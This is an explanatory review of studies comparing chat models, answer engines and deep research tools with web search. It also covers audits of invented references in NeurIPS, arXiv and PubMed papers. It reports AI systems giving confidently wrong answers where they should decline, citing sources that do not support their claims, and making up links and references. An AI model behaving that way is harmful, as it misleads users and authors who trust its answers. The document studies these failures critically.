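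Mittal and colleagues describe the ChatGPT group's learning as worse on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their p-value of 0.069 is for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. The high dropout rate adds to the uncertainty, because people who found ChatGPT useful or frustrating may have been more likely to leave.

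The two groups differed most on a question about reading a nutrition label, which 57% of ChatGPT users and 95% of Google users answered correctly. Before the eight days, they had done about equally well on it. Some ChatGPT users said they had missed seeing real labels. The result is only suggestive, because Mittal and colleagues compared the groups on nine multiple-choice questions, and the difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons.

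The participants' diaries may explain how such a gap could arise. The table shows the share of each group's entries that mentioned each behaviour.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT (%) | Google (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a narrow question | 33 | 4 |
| Browsed without a specific aim | 9 | 44 |
| Checked another source | 3 | 19 |
| Took away general principles | 66 | 97 |
| Took away a ready-made product, such as a meal plan | 47 | 6 |

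ChatGPT users often asked about themselves. One gave a rough height, weight and activity level and asked how much protein, fat and carbohydrate to eat. Details like these should prevent a generic answer, but a person who learns their own protein target may still be unable to judge a food label or somebody else's diet. That requires the general rule, which they may not learn by asking a specific question.

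ChatGPT did not always give the general rule even when asked for it. When another participant asked how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should have, it gave a meal plan and offered a grocery list. A Google user who searched for much the same thing found a blog where a dietitian explained that carbohydrates should make up 45% to 65% of total calories in an average diet.

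## Answer engines compared with web search

The participants in Mittal and colleagues' study had either a chat model or a list of web pages. An answer engine combines the two, but its links help only if people open them and the pages support the summary.

### How people choose between chat and search

Some people use a chat model because their question is too specific for a search engine. In *Push me, pull you*, Shah, Makri and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven people about a time they had used a chat model to find information and watched thirteen others use one. One participant, in the US on a student visa, wanted to use cryptocurrency to move money from an Indian bank account to an American one, and couldn't find a credible web page about that exact situation. Others wanted to avoid alarming or partisan web pages, or liked that they could ask a chat model the same question repeatedly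 without annoying anyone.

Some of their reasons for trusting the answers were weak. One participant thought ChatGPT was being objective because it wrote that something "can" discourage athletes instead of "will". Another asked whether raising interest rates curbs inflation and felt that ChatGPT had confirmed their doubts, although it had not said whether raising rates works. The study is small, and many of its participants came from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common these reasons are.

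In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) had 22 people think aloud while answering four yes-or-no health questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain. The screen had web search on one side and GPT-3.5, without sources, on the other. Eight people switched from search to chat because they were unhappy with the search results. Nobody left the chat because they were unhappy with its results, since it always gave an answer. Some did go back to the search engine to check that answer.

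People who used only the chat tended to be more confident of the answer beforehand, averaging 3.5 out of 7, compared with 2.2 for those who used both tools. In 16 of the 17 chat-only cases, they made no attempt to verify the chat's answer.

People mostly used chat alone for the easy questions, so its 76% share of correct answers can't be fairly compared with the 77% for search alone. Two of the four questions were easy, with 43 of 44 answers correct, and two were hard, with 11 of 44 correct. The published counts imply that on the hard questions, people got 5 or 6 of 11 right with search alone, 5 or 6 of 29 with both tools, and at most 1 of 4 with chat alone. These numbers are tiny, and people chose their own tools, but they give no reason to think that chat was as good as search on hard questions.

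Before looking for information, 64% and 59% of people answered the two hard questions correctly, mostly by guessing. After looking, people did worse but were more confident, with ratings rising from about 1 or 2 out of 7 to 5 or more.

### What 21 experts noticed

Citations might make people more careful. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, studied this with 21 people, mostly doctoral students and researchers in fields such as medicine, artificial intelligence and transport engineering. Each used Google and one answer engine (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). They brought technical questions from their own fields and also asked one-sided questions about public debates, such as why zoos should exist or why they should not.

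Venkit and colleagues identified 16 limitations of answer engines from participants' comments. The table gives the number of participants who raised each one. The last column is an inference about what a user needs in order to notice the problem.

| Part | Limitation | Participants | Needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Too little detail | 21 | Knowledge of the subject |
| Answer text | One-sided answers to debate questions | 19 | Awareness of the other side |
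| Answer text | Too much confidence | 16 | Knowledge of what is disputed |
| Answer text | Simplistic writing | 14 | Some knowledge of the subject |
| Citations | Source does not support the statement | 21 | Opening the source |
| Citations | Selective use of a source | 19 | Opening the source |
| Citations | Statements without a citation | 18 | A look at the answer |
| Citations | No explanation of why it chose a source | 15 | A look at the answer |
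| Sources | Too few sources | 19 | A look at the answer |
| Sources | Sources listed but not cited | 13 | A look at the answer |
| Sources | Untrustworthy or outdated sources | 12 | Some knowledge of the field |
| Sources | Several sources with the same content | 12 | Opening the sources |
| User control | No way to choose or remove sources | 17 | Using the product |
| User control | Engine assumes a context instead of asking | 17 | Knowing what one meant |
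| User control | Checking takes extra work | 14 | Trying to check |
| User control | Unfamiliar citation format | 12 | A look at the answer |

All 21 participants, who were experts asking about their own subjects, found the answers short of detail, and many called them generic. This is evidence that a well-informed question isn't enough to get a detailed answer. The design of the products may be part of the reason, as the engines of October 2024 cited only three sources per answer on average. The study included no novices, who may have received even worse answers. It also counted how many people made each complaint rather than how many answers had the problem.

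Ten participants also complained that the engines answered questions that have no answer yet. One asked about a combination of three topics, knowing that no paper had studied it, and the engine answered anyway. A newcomer would probably have concluded that the research existed.

Anyone can open a cited page, but it may take training to judge whether a research paper supports a sentence. One expert recognised a statement as true but couldn't find it in the cited source. A newcomer who checked the source would find the same mismatch but couldn't tell whether the statement was true.

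Even the experts opened few sources. They clicked on about four results per question with Google and about one with the answer engines, partly because Google users have to open a page to read much at all. Their opinions also affected how much they checked. On the debate questions, they clicked on an average of 1.7 sources when the question went against their views and 0.5 when it agreed with them.

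### Speed, accuracy and a wrong figure for cargo space

A controlled experiment can show what happens when people accept an answer without checking it. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from spring 2023 in which 90 people decided which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine built on Bing, and the other used GPT-3.5, which answered from memory and gave no links.

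Each person compared five pairs of cars. The researchers chose the last pair because the model tended to get the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space wrong. It mixed up the figures for seats up and seats folded down.

| | Web search | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four routine tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the task the model tended to get wrong | 93% | 47% |

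The web search group had an error rate of about 7% to 8% on both kinds of task, which serves as a baseline for ordinary human error. The chat model's users were twice as fast and about as accurate on the routine tasks (the difference was not significant), but they did far worse on the last task.

Which tool gives better results overall therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. At face value, the chat model's users gained 3 percentage points on routine tasks and lost 46 on the last. If a share *e* of all tasks resembles the last one, the gains and losses cancel out when

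3(1 − *e*) = 46*e*, so *e* = 3/49, or about 6%.

Above 6%, people would make better decisions with web search. The 3-point gain could be due to chance, so the real threshold may be lower.

How people asked also mattered. On the last task, 30 of the 51 people in the chat group sent only one query. Of these, 23 got a wrong answer from the model and accepted it, and most of them had pasted in the question from the task. The other seven, who tended to put the question in their own words, got a correct answer. All 11 people who sent four or more queries chose correctly, probably because they asked for each measurement separately. The people who pasted in the question resemble the novices in Li and colleagues' exam.

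Nobody in the chat group asked again after getting a wrong answer. The group rated its results as reliable as the web search group rated its own, and enjoyed the experience more.

In a second experiment, 120 people used an older model, GPT-3. For some of them, the software marked a number in the answer red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On a task where the model's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red marks, and 58% when the software also marked the more probable numbers green. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again.

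The test conditions were close to a best case for the colours. Spatharioti and colleagues chose an error that came with a low probability, and they gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first on that task, so asking again led to the right figure. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose wrongly. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its mistake, or assign a high probability to a wrong number, which would then not be marked red.

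### How to test a citation

The chat model in those experiments gave no sources. When an answer does have citations, a checker can test them by splitting the text into single claims, opening the cited pages and looking for each claim. For people doing this by hand, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) recommends also looking for citations in neighbouring sentences and searching the source for paraphrases of the claim.

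Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used a language model to sort claims into five categories. A claim is "clear" if a cited page states it directly and "vague" if the page supports it only in broader terms. These two count as supported. The other three do not:

- **Ambiguous:** the sources disagree. An overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, but one cited page gave 2023.
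- **Incorrect:** a source contradicts the claim. An overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, but the cited page explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- **Omitted:** no cited page mentions the claim. An overview offered tickets for the Coachella festival on AXS, a site that none of its sources named.

The result also depends on what the checker counts. Suppose an answer contains ten factual statements. Eight have citations, and the cited pages support six of those eight.

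| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cited statements with support | 6 / 8 | 75% |
| All statements with support | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| All statements with a citation that fails | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| All statements without a citation | 2 / 10 | 20% |

If a test requires every statement to have support, an answer with even one unsupported statement fails, which makes the test hard for long answers to pass. If each statement has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of ten-statement answers pass.

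None of these measures shows whether a statement is true, because a cited page can support the statement and still be wrong. A true statement can also have a useless citation, as a participant in Venkit and colleagues' study found.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

An early test gave answer engines the simpler task of identifying a news article from an excerpt. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism published the results in March 2025 in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The team took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight engines for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

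The engines often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. The engines also made up links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals. The comparison favored Google, because the team had chosen only excerpts whose source appeared in Google's first three results, and because keyword search is best at matching exact quotations.

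Three newer studies examined the AI Overviews above Google's search results. Xu and colleagues collected Overviews in March and April 2026 by searching for trending topics, about half of them in sport. Oumi, an AI company, tested them with more than 4,000 difficult factual questions for the *New York Times*. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 3,611 health questions in September 2026.

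| Study | What the checker compared claims with | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The text of all the cited pages it could read | 89.0% of claims |
| Oumi | Only the passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | The pages cited for each statement | 56.7% of cited statements |

Differences in method probably explain much of the spread. Oumi's checker counted a claim as unsupported even if the support was elsewhere on the same page. Xu and colleagues' checker could not read social media or video pages, and it marked weather forecasts as wrong when the page had since changed. If the social media and video pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

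The studies also used different questions. In Xu and colleagues' data, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, but the category included only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used questions from a medical benchmark, which averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation. Support may be much weaker for such questions than for trending searches, but confirming this would require testing both with the same checker.

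Agnoli and colleagues found that more detailed questions were less likely to get any citations. Questions whose overviews cited no sources averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for the rest. A user who carefully describes a medical problem may therefore get an answer that is harder to check.

GPT-4.1 also graded the overviews against checklists written by physicians. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covered key steps, caveats and warning signs. Overviews that were better supported by their citations were no more accurate. One overview told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

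An answer engine can become more accurate while its links support fewer of its correct answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that in Oumi's test, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91% when Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of those correct answers that users could not verify through the links also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google said that the study had "serious holes", that its questions were unlike real searches, and that some of its reference answers were wrong.

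The top search results may be slightly better sources than those an AI overview cites. Xu and colleagues scored websites' credibility from 0 to 1, and the first three search results averaged 0.753, compared with 0.736 for the overviews' sources. The overviews' sources scored higher than the first page of results as a whole, where half the links led to social media and similar sites. Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews' sources scored lower than the top five results on four of six criteria.

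Newcomers may see more of these summaries than experts do. Google showed an overview for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that people who know less about a topic are more likely to type a question, but they had no user data to test this. They also cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making people more satisfied.

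### Deep research tools

Deep research tools, such as ChatGPT Deep Research, write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in their own research tool. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the share of claims that the cited pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right topic therefore still knows little about whether it supports the claim.

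More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

The scoring may also have contributed to the drop. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and checked each source separately. If a sentence combines one fact from each of two papers, both citations can fail even though the papers together support it. Longer research probably produces more sentences like this.

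Errors can also enter before the tool starts writing the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* examines a system in which some programs read sources and write one-page notes, and another writes the report, partly from those notes. If a note misstates a source, the report can be wrong about that source even when it repeats the note accurately.

Commercial products have scored higher in some tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another test, based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These tests measured whether a source supports the claim, which is a separate problem from citing a nonexistent source.

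None of these citation studies had people write reports on the same questions, so there is no human error rate to compare with the tools' scores.

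## Invented references in published papers

Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, used an AI app to polish one of his papers, and it inserted an *invented reference*, a citation to a work that does not exist. According to CBS News, the reference got through several layers of peer review before anyone noticed. Invented references have become much more common since 2023 because some researchers now take references from a model without opening the source, even though they know their own subjects well and can look up a title in seconds.

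### How a model makes up a reference

References follow a rigid format of authors, title, journal or conference, and year. A model answering from memory fills in each part with tokens that are likely given the reference lists in its training text. These tokens usually form the real reference if one famous paper dominates the topic. If a topic has hundreds of similar papers, the model may combine a common surname, a typical title and a well-known journal into a reference that matches none of them.

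*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them from 2025, by asking for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 51%. It rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, as one would expect from models with a training cutoff. The references that came up most often in repeated runs were to famous papers. Researchers would probably see lower rates in practice, because "give me 20 papers in this field" is a very vague request.

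Models that look papers up do much better at citing real ones. GPT-5 named real papers when it searched the web for solutions to Erdős problems. *GhostCite* reports no consistent benefit from turning on web search, but cautions that the setting in the third-party service it used may not have activated the models' full search tools.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from two literature search tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found that none were invented. He describes a design that such tools appear to use, in which software labels each paper it retrieves and the model cites the labels. Ordinary code then checks that every label belongs to a retrieved paper and adds the reference details, so the model cannot make them up.

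With this design, a model can still describe a real paper wrongly. If it cites a drug trial in adults as evidence about children, the authors, title and identifier can all be correct, and someone has to read the trial to find the mistake. The tests of answer engines looked for such mistakes, while audits of published papers mostly check whether the cited work exists.

### One hundred cases from NeurIPS

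GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found 100 invented references in 53 papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts them into five types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly fabricated | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
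| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Real identifier, wrong paper | 4 | A working arXiv number that leads to a paper with a different title and authors |
| Unfilled template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title only | 1 | A nonexistent article that resembles a real researcher's work |

The types overlap, and Ansari sorted the references alone. A wholly fabricated reference usually has a plausible title too, so its type depends on which fault stands out most. Ansari also reports that all 100 references combined several faults, but this follows from the procedure, which gave every reference a secondary type.

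The types still help explain why reviewers miss invented references. A reviewer who recognises the authors' names may not check the title, and one who clicks a working link may not notice that it leads to a different paper.

One fabricated reference, about estimating depth from images, also appeared in an early version of another preprint. Ansari thinks a model learned it from there, though the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it by hand.

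People were copying references to nonexistent works long before AI. In 1887 a Czech researcher published a paper called "O úplavici", meaning "On dysentery", and other writers mistook the title for the author's name. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* recounts how people who hadn't read the paper kept citing "O. Uplavici", and how a well-known zoological catalogue eventually credited this nonexistent author with a doctorate. More recently, the *GhostCite* team found the same wrong title for a real paper in 16 conference papers. They suspect the error came from the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers. An invented or garbled reference doesn't prove that the person citing it used AI.

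### Two audits of the same archive

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by estimating the total number of invented references without classifying individual ones. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. Their software searched for each reference's title in two large databases, removed references to non-academic sources, tried again with cleaned-up titles and finally searched Google Scholar.

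A few references always remain unmatched because of typos or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues used the unmatched rate from before chat models as a baseline and attributed only the excess to invention. For example, if 50 in every 10,000 references were unmatched in 2021 and 89 in 2025, they would estimate that 39 in every 10,000, or 0.39%, were invented. The method can't identify which of the unmatched references were invented.

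The estimate for arXiv in August 2025 was 0.39%. It was 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central and 1.91% for SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025.

They call this figure conservative, partly because they treated any title cited by several papers as real, including inventions that had been widely copied. But nearly two thirds of their estimate for August comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample and evidently scaled up the result. The estimate also includes any other increase in unmatched references after 2022, such as from more citations of very recent work that the databases had not yet added.

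Topaz later led an audit of PubMed Central's open-access articles, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software compared each reference with the database record for its identifier. When the two did not match, the software searched four databases for the cited title, and the reference counted as invented if none of them had it.

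Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references they could check. In 2023, 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one invented reference. This rose to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 by early 2026.

The two audits give very different estimates of how common invented references are. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Papers in their audit averaged 39 checkable references, so about 0.013% of references were invented, or 1 in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central, or 1 in 370, which is about 20 times as high. PubMed Central papers in their sample averaged 51 references, so their estimate implies roughly one invented reference for every seven papers.

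The identifiers are probably the main reason. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the Topaz audit left out references without a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent study has no such identifier, so the audit could find an invented reference only if it carried a false identifier or one belonging to another paper. Topaz and colleagues found that 91% of the flagged references were invented, but they did not measure how many invented references they missed.

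Their evidence that the problem is growing is stronger, because they used the same method throughout. If the 9% of false alarms were spread evenly over all the papers, they would account for about 1.5 of the roughly 4 cases per 10,000 papers in 2023, but only 1.5 of the 57 in early 2026. The true increase would then be steeper than the twelvefold rise they report. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but said that considerable detail about the methods was missing, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

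Researchers who publish invented references tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues found that last authors on arXiv papers with likely invented references had published 62% fewer papers by the end of 2022 than last authors on similar papers without them. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of likely invented references. Experienced researchers may be quicker to notice that a paper in their field doesn't exist, but newer researchers may also use chat models more, and the audit can't separate the two explanations.

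### One per cent or one in twenty?

Estimates of how many NeurIPS papers contain invented references vary widely, even though anyone can download the papers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about 5% of NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely invented references. GPTZero found at least one invented reference in about 1% of that year's papers.

| Audit | What counted | Final check | NeurIPS papers affected |
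|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Nonexistent works and real ones with false details | Staff checked every flagged reference | 1.1% in 2025, with at least one |
| *GhostCite* | Works whose titles could not be matched, including real works under a wrong title | Assistants checked every flagged reference at least twice | 1.5% in 2020–2025, with at least one |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Nonexistent works and real ones with largely wrong authors | Software searched the web for unresolved cases | About 5% in 2025, with at least two |

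The definitions explain part of the difference. A reference with a real title but invented authors passes the *GhostCite* check, which compares only titles, but Russinovich and colleagues count it as a failure. However, GPTZero also counted references with false authors, so its much lower figure must have another cause. GPTZero's staff may have cleared many doubtful cases that software would have counted, or its software may have missed more. The gap is also larger than fivefold, because the 5% leaves out papers with a single invented reference.

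Russinovich and colleagues report that usually fewer than 1% of references were invented, but even a rate this low could leave one paper in twenty with two or more. Suppose a paper has 50 references, and each has a 0.7% chance of being invented, independently of the others. The chance that none is invented is 0.993⁵⁰, or about 70%. The chance that exactly one is invented is 50 × 0.007 × 0.993⁴⁹, or about 25%, which leaves about a 5% chance of two or more.

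Invented references probably cluster, because an author who pastes in one reference without checking it is likely to paste in others. An even lower rate could therefore produce the same result. But false alarms could also produce it. Software that wrongly flagged 0.7% of real references would flag two or more in 5% of papers, even if every reference was real.

*GhostCite* found a far lower rate per reference. It confirmed 739 invalid references out of 2.2 million in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences, or about 1 in 3,000. Of these, 603 could not be traced at all, and the rest were real works with wrong details. At 39 references per paper, that is 1.3 invalid references per 100 papers, but because some papers had several, only 1.07% of papers had any.

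### False alarms

In January 2026, İlter published an audit of 50 surveys of language model research, reporting that 17% of their references appeared not to exist. When he rechecked the surveys, he found that none of the 939 references he had flagged was invented. In the revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), he explains that his software had often copied extra text along with a paper's identifier, so the lookup failed. The software had also extracted no references from 16 of the surveys.

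The second audit found 13 invented references among the 9,012 that could be checked (0.14%), and 11 of the 13 were in two papers. Nine of the 13 combined a real paper's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. An automatic comparison of author names caught only two of those nine, so software can miss invented references as well as wrongly flag real ones.

Other teams have avoided İlter's original mistake by checking flagged references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology. Software flagged references in 2,950 papers, but only 295 of these contained an invented one. Of those 295 papers, 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The chance that a paper contained an invented reference was 5% if one reference was flagged and 77% if four or more were.

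In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free citation checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were correct and 33 were invented or had serious errors.

| Checker | Bad references caught (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
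| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Russinovich and colleagues developed RefChecker for their audit. Badalova and Mayr found 36 false alarms from RefChecker, but they counted flags for any kind of error, while Russinovich and colleagues counted only nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists. The false alarms therefore don't mean that half of the cases in the audit are wrong.

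The false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary papers, where invented references are rare. Suppose 40 of 10,000 references are invented, roughly Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv. At the rates in the table, Hallucinator would catch 35 of them but also flag about 3,900 real references, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be right. Those rates come from a test of only three documents, and better results are possible. *GhostCite* flagged only 2,530 of 2.2 million references after removing text-recognition errors, few enough for 16 assistants to check in a month.

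Asking a chat model to check references is unreliable. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPT-5.2 caught many invented references but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate ones.

### Rejections and bans

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited works that did not exist. According to ACL (2026), software flagged possible problems during the final checks, and senior organisers then confirmed them by hand. ACL argues that authors must verify every reference, whoever or whatever wrote it. The authors had to resubmit through the normal process.

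In a paper ACL published at the same conference, Sakai and colleagues argue against penalising authors for invented references alone. They found a nonexistent ACL paper listed in Google Scholar, so an author could have copied the reference without using AI. They would rather give authors a checking tool before submission and let them correct mistakes. Their argument is strongest for a single bad reference, but an author who copies a reference from Google Scholar without opening the paper has still cited something they haven't read.

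The preprint archive arXiv can now ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references, that they did not check a model's output. Tay reports that after the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will. The high standard of proof seems sensible given how often checkers are wrong.

Checking references before publication would prevent many of these cases. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each, though people still have to review the results. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 85% of the invented references in bioRxiv preprints were still there after ordinary peer review, when journals published the papers.

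*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* suggests a more radical change, in which reviewers would stop demanding a detailed discussion of earlier work and authors would instead publish a record of an AI-assisted literature search. This would remove a reason to pad reference lists, but authors would also read even fewer of the papers themselves.

### Whether the findings still stand

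The NeurIPS board said in response to GPTZero's report that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. The board told Goldman (2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*) that an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

This explanation fits the 27 references that mixed real and false details better than the 66 wholly fabricated ones, which resemble no real paper. The board's main point is still reasonable for much of machine learning. If a paper reports that a new method beats an old one in an experiment, a false reference in its introduction doesn't change the result.

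A review article's conclusions rest on the studies it cites. Topaz and colleagues found a 57% higher rate of invented references in reviews than in other papers. In one 2025 paper about a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented. Retraction Watch reports that Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called their analysis "simplistic". He distinguishes between invented references that matter to a paper's scientific conclusions and those that don't, whereas a simple count treats them the same.

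Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the invented studies, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

### Real papers that nobody read

A researcher could pass all of these audits by asking a model for 30 references and confirming that they exist, without reading any of them. How often this happens is unknown. In the *GhostCite* survey, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI (17%) said they cite papers that AI suggests without reading them. The true share may be higher, because people tend to under-report careless habits, but the survey was small and partly recruited through social media.

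Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to credit authors who have already published a lot and are widely cited. In papers with invented references, the real references favour prominent authors more than those in similar papers do. This is indirect evidence that some of the real references came from a model too. However, inexperienced researchers may also cite famous authors because theirs are the only names they know, and a reference list doesn't show whether anyone opened the papers.
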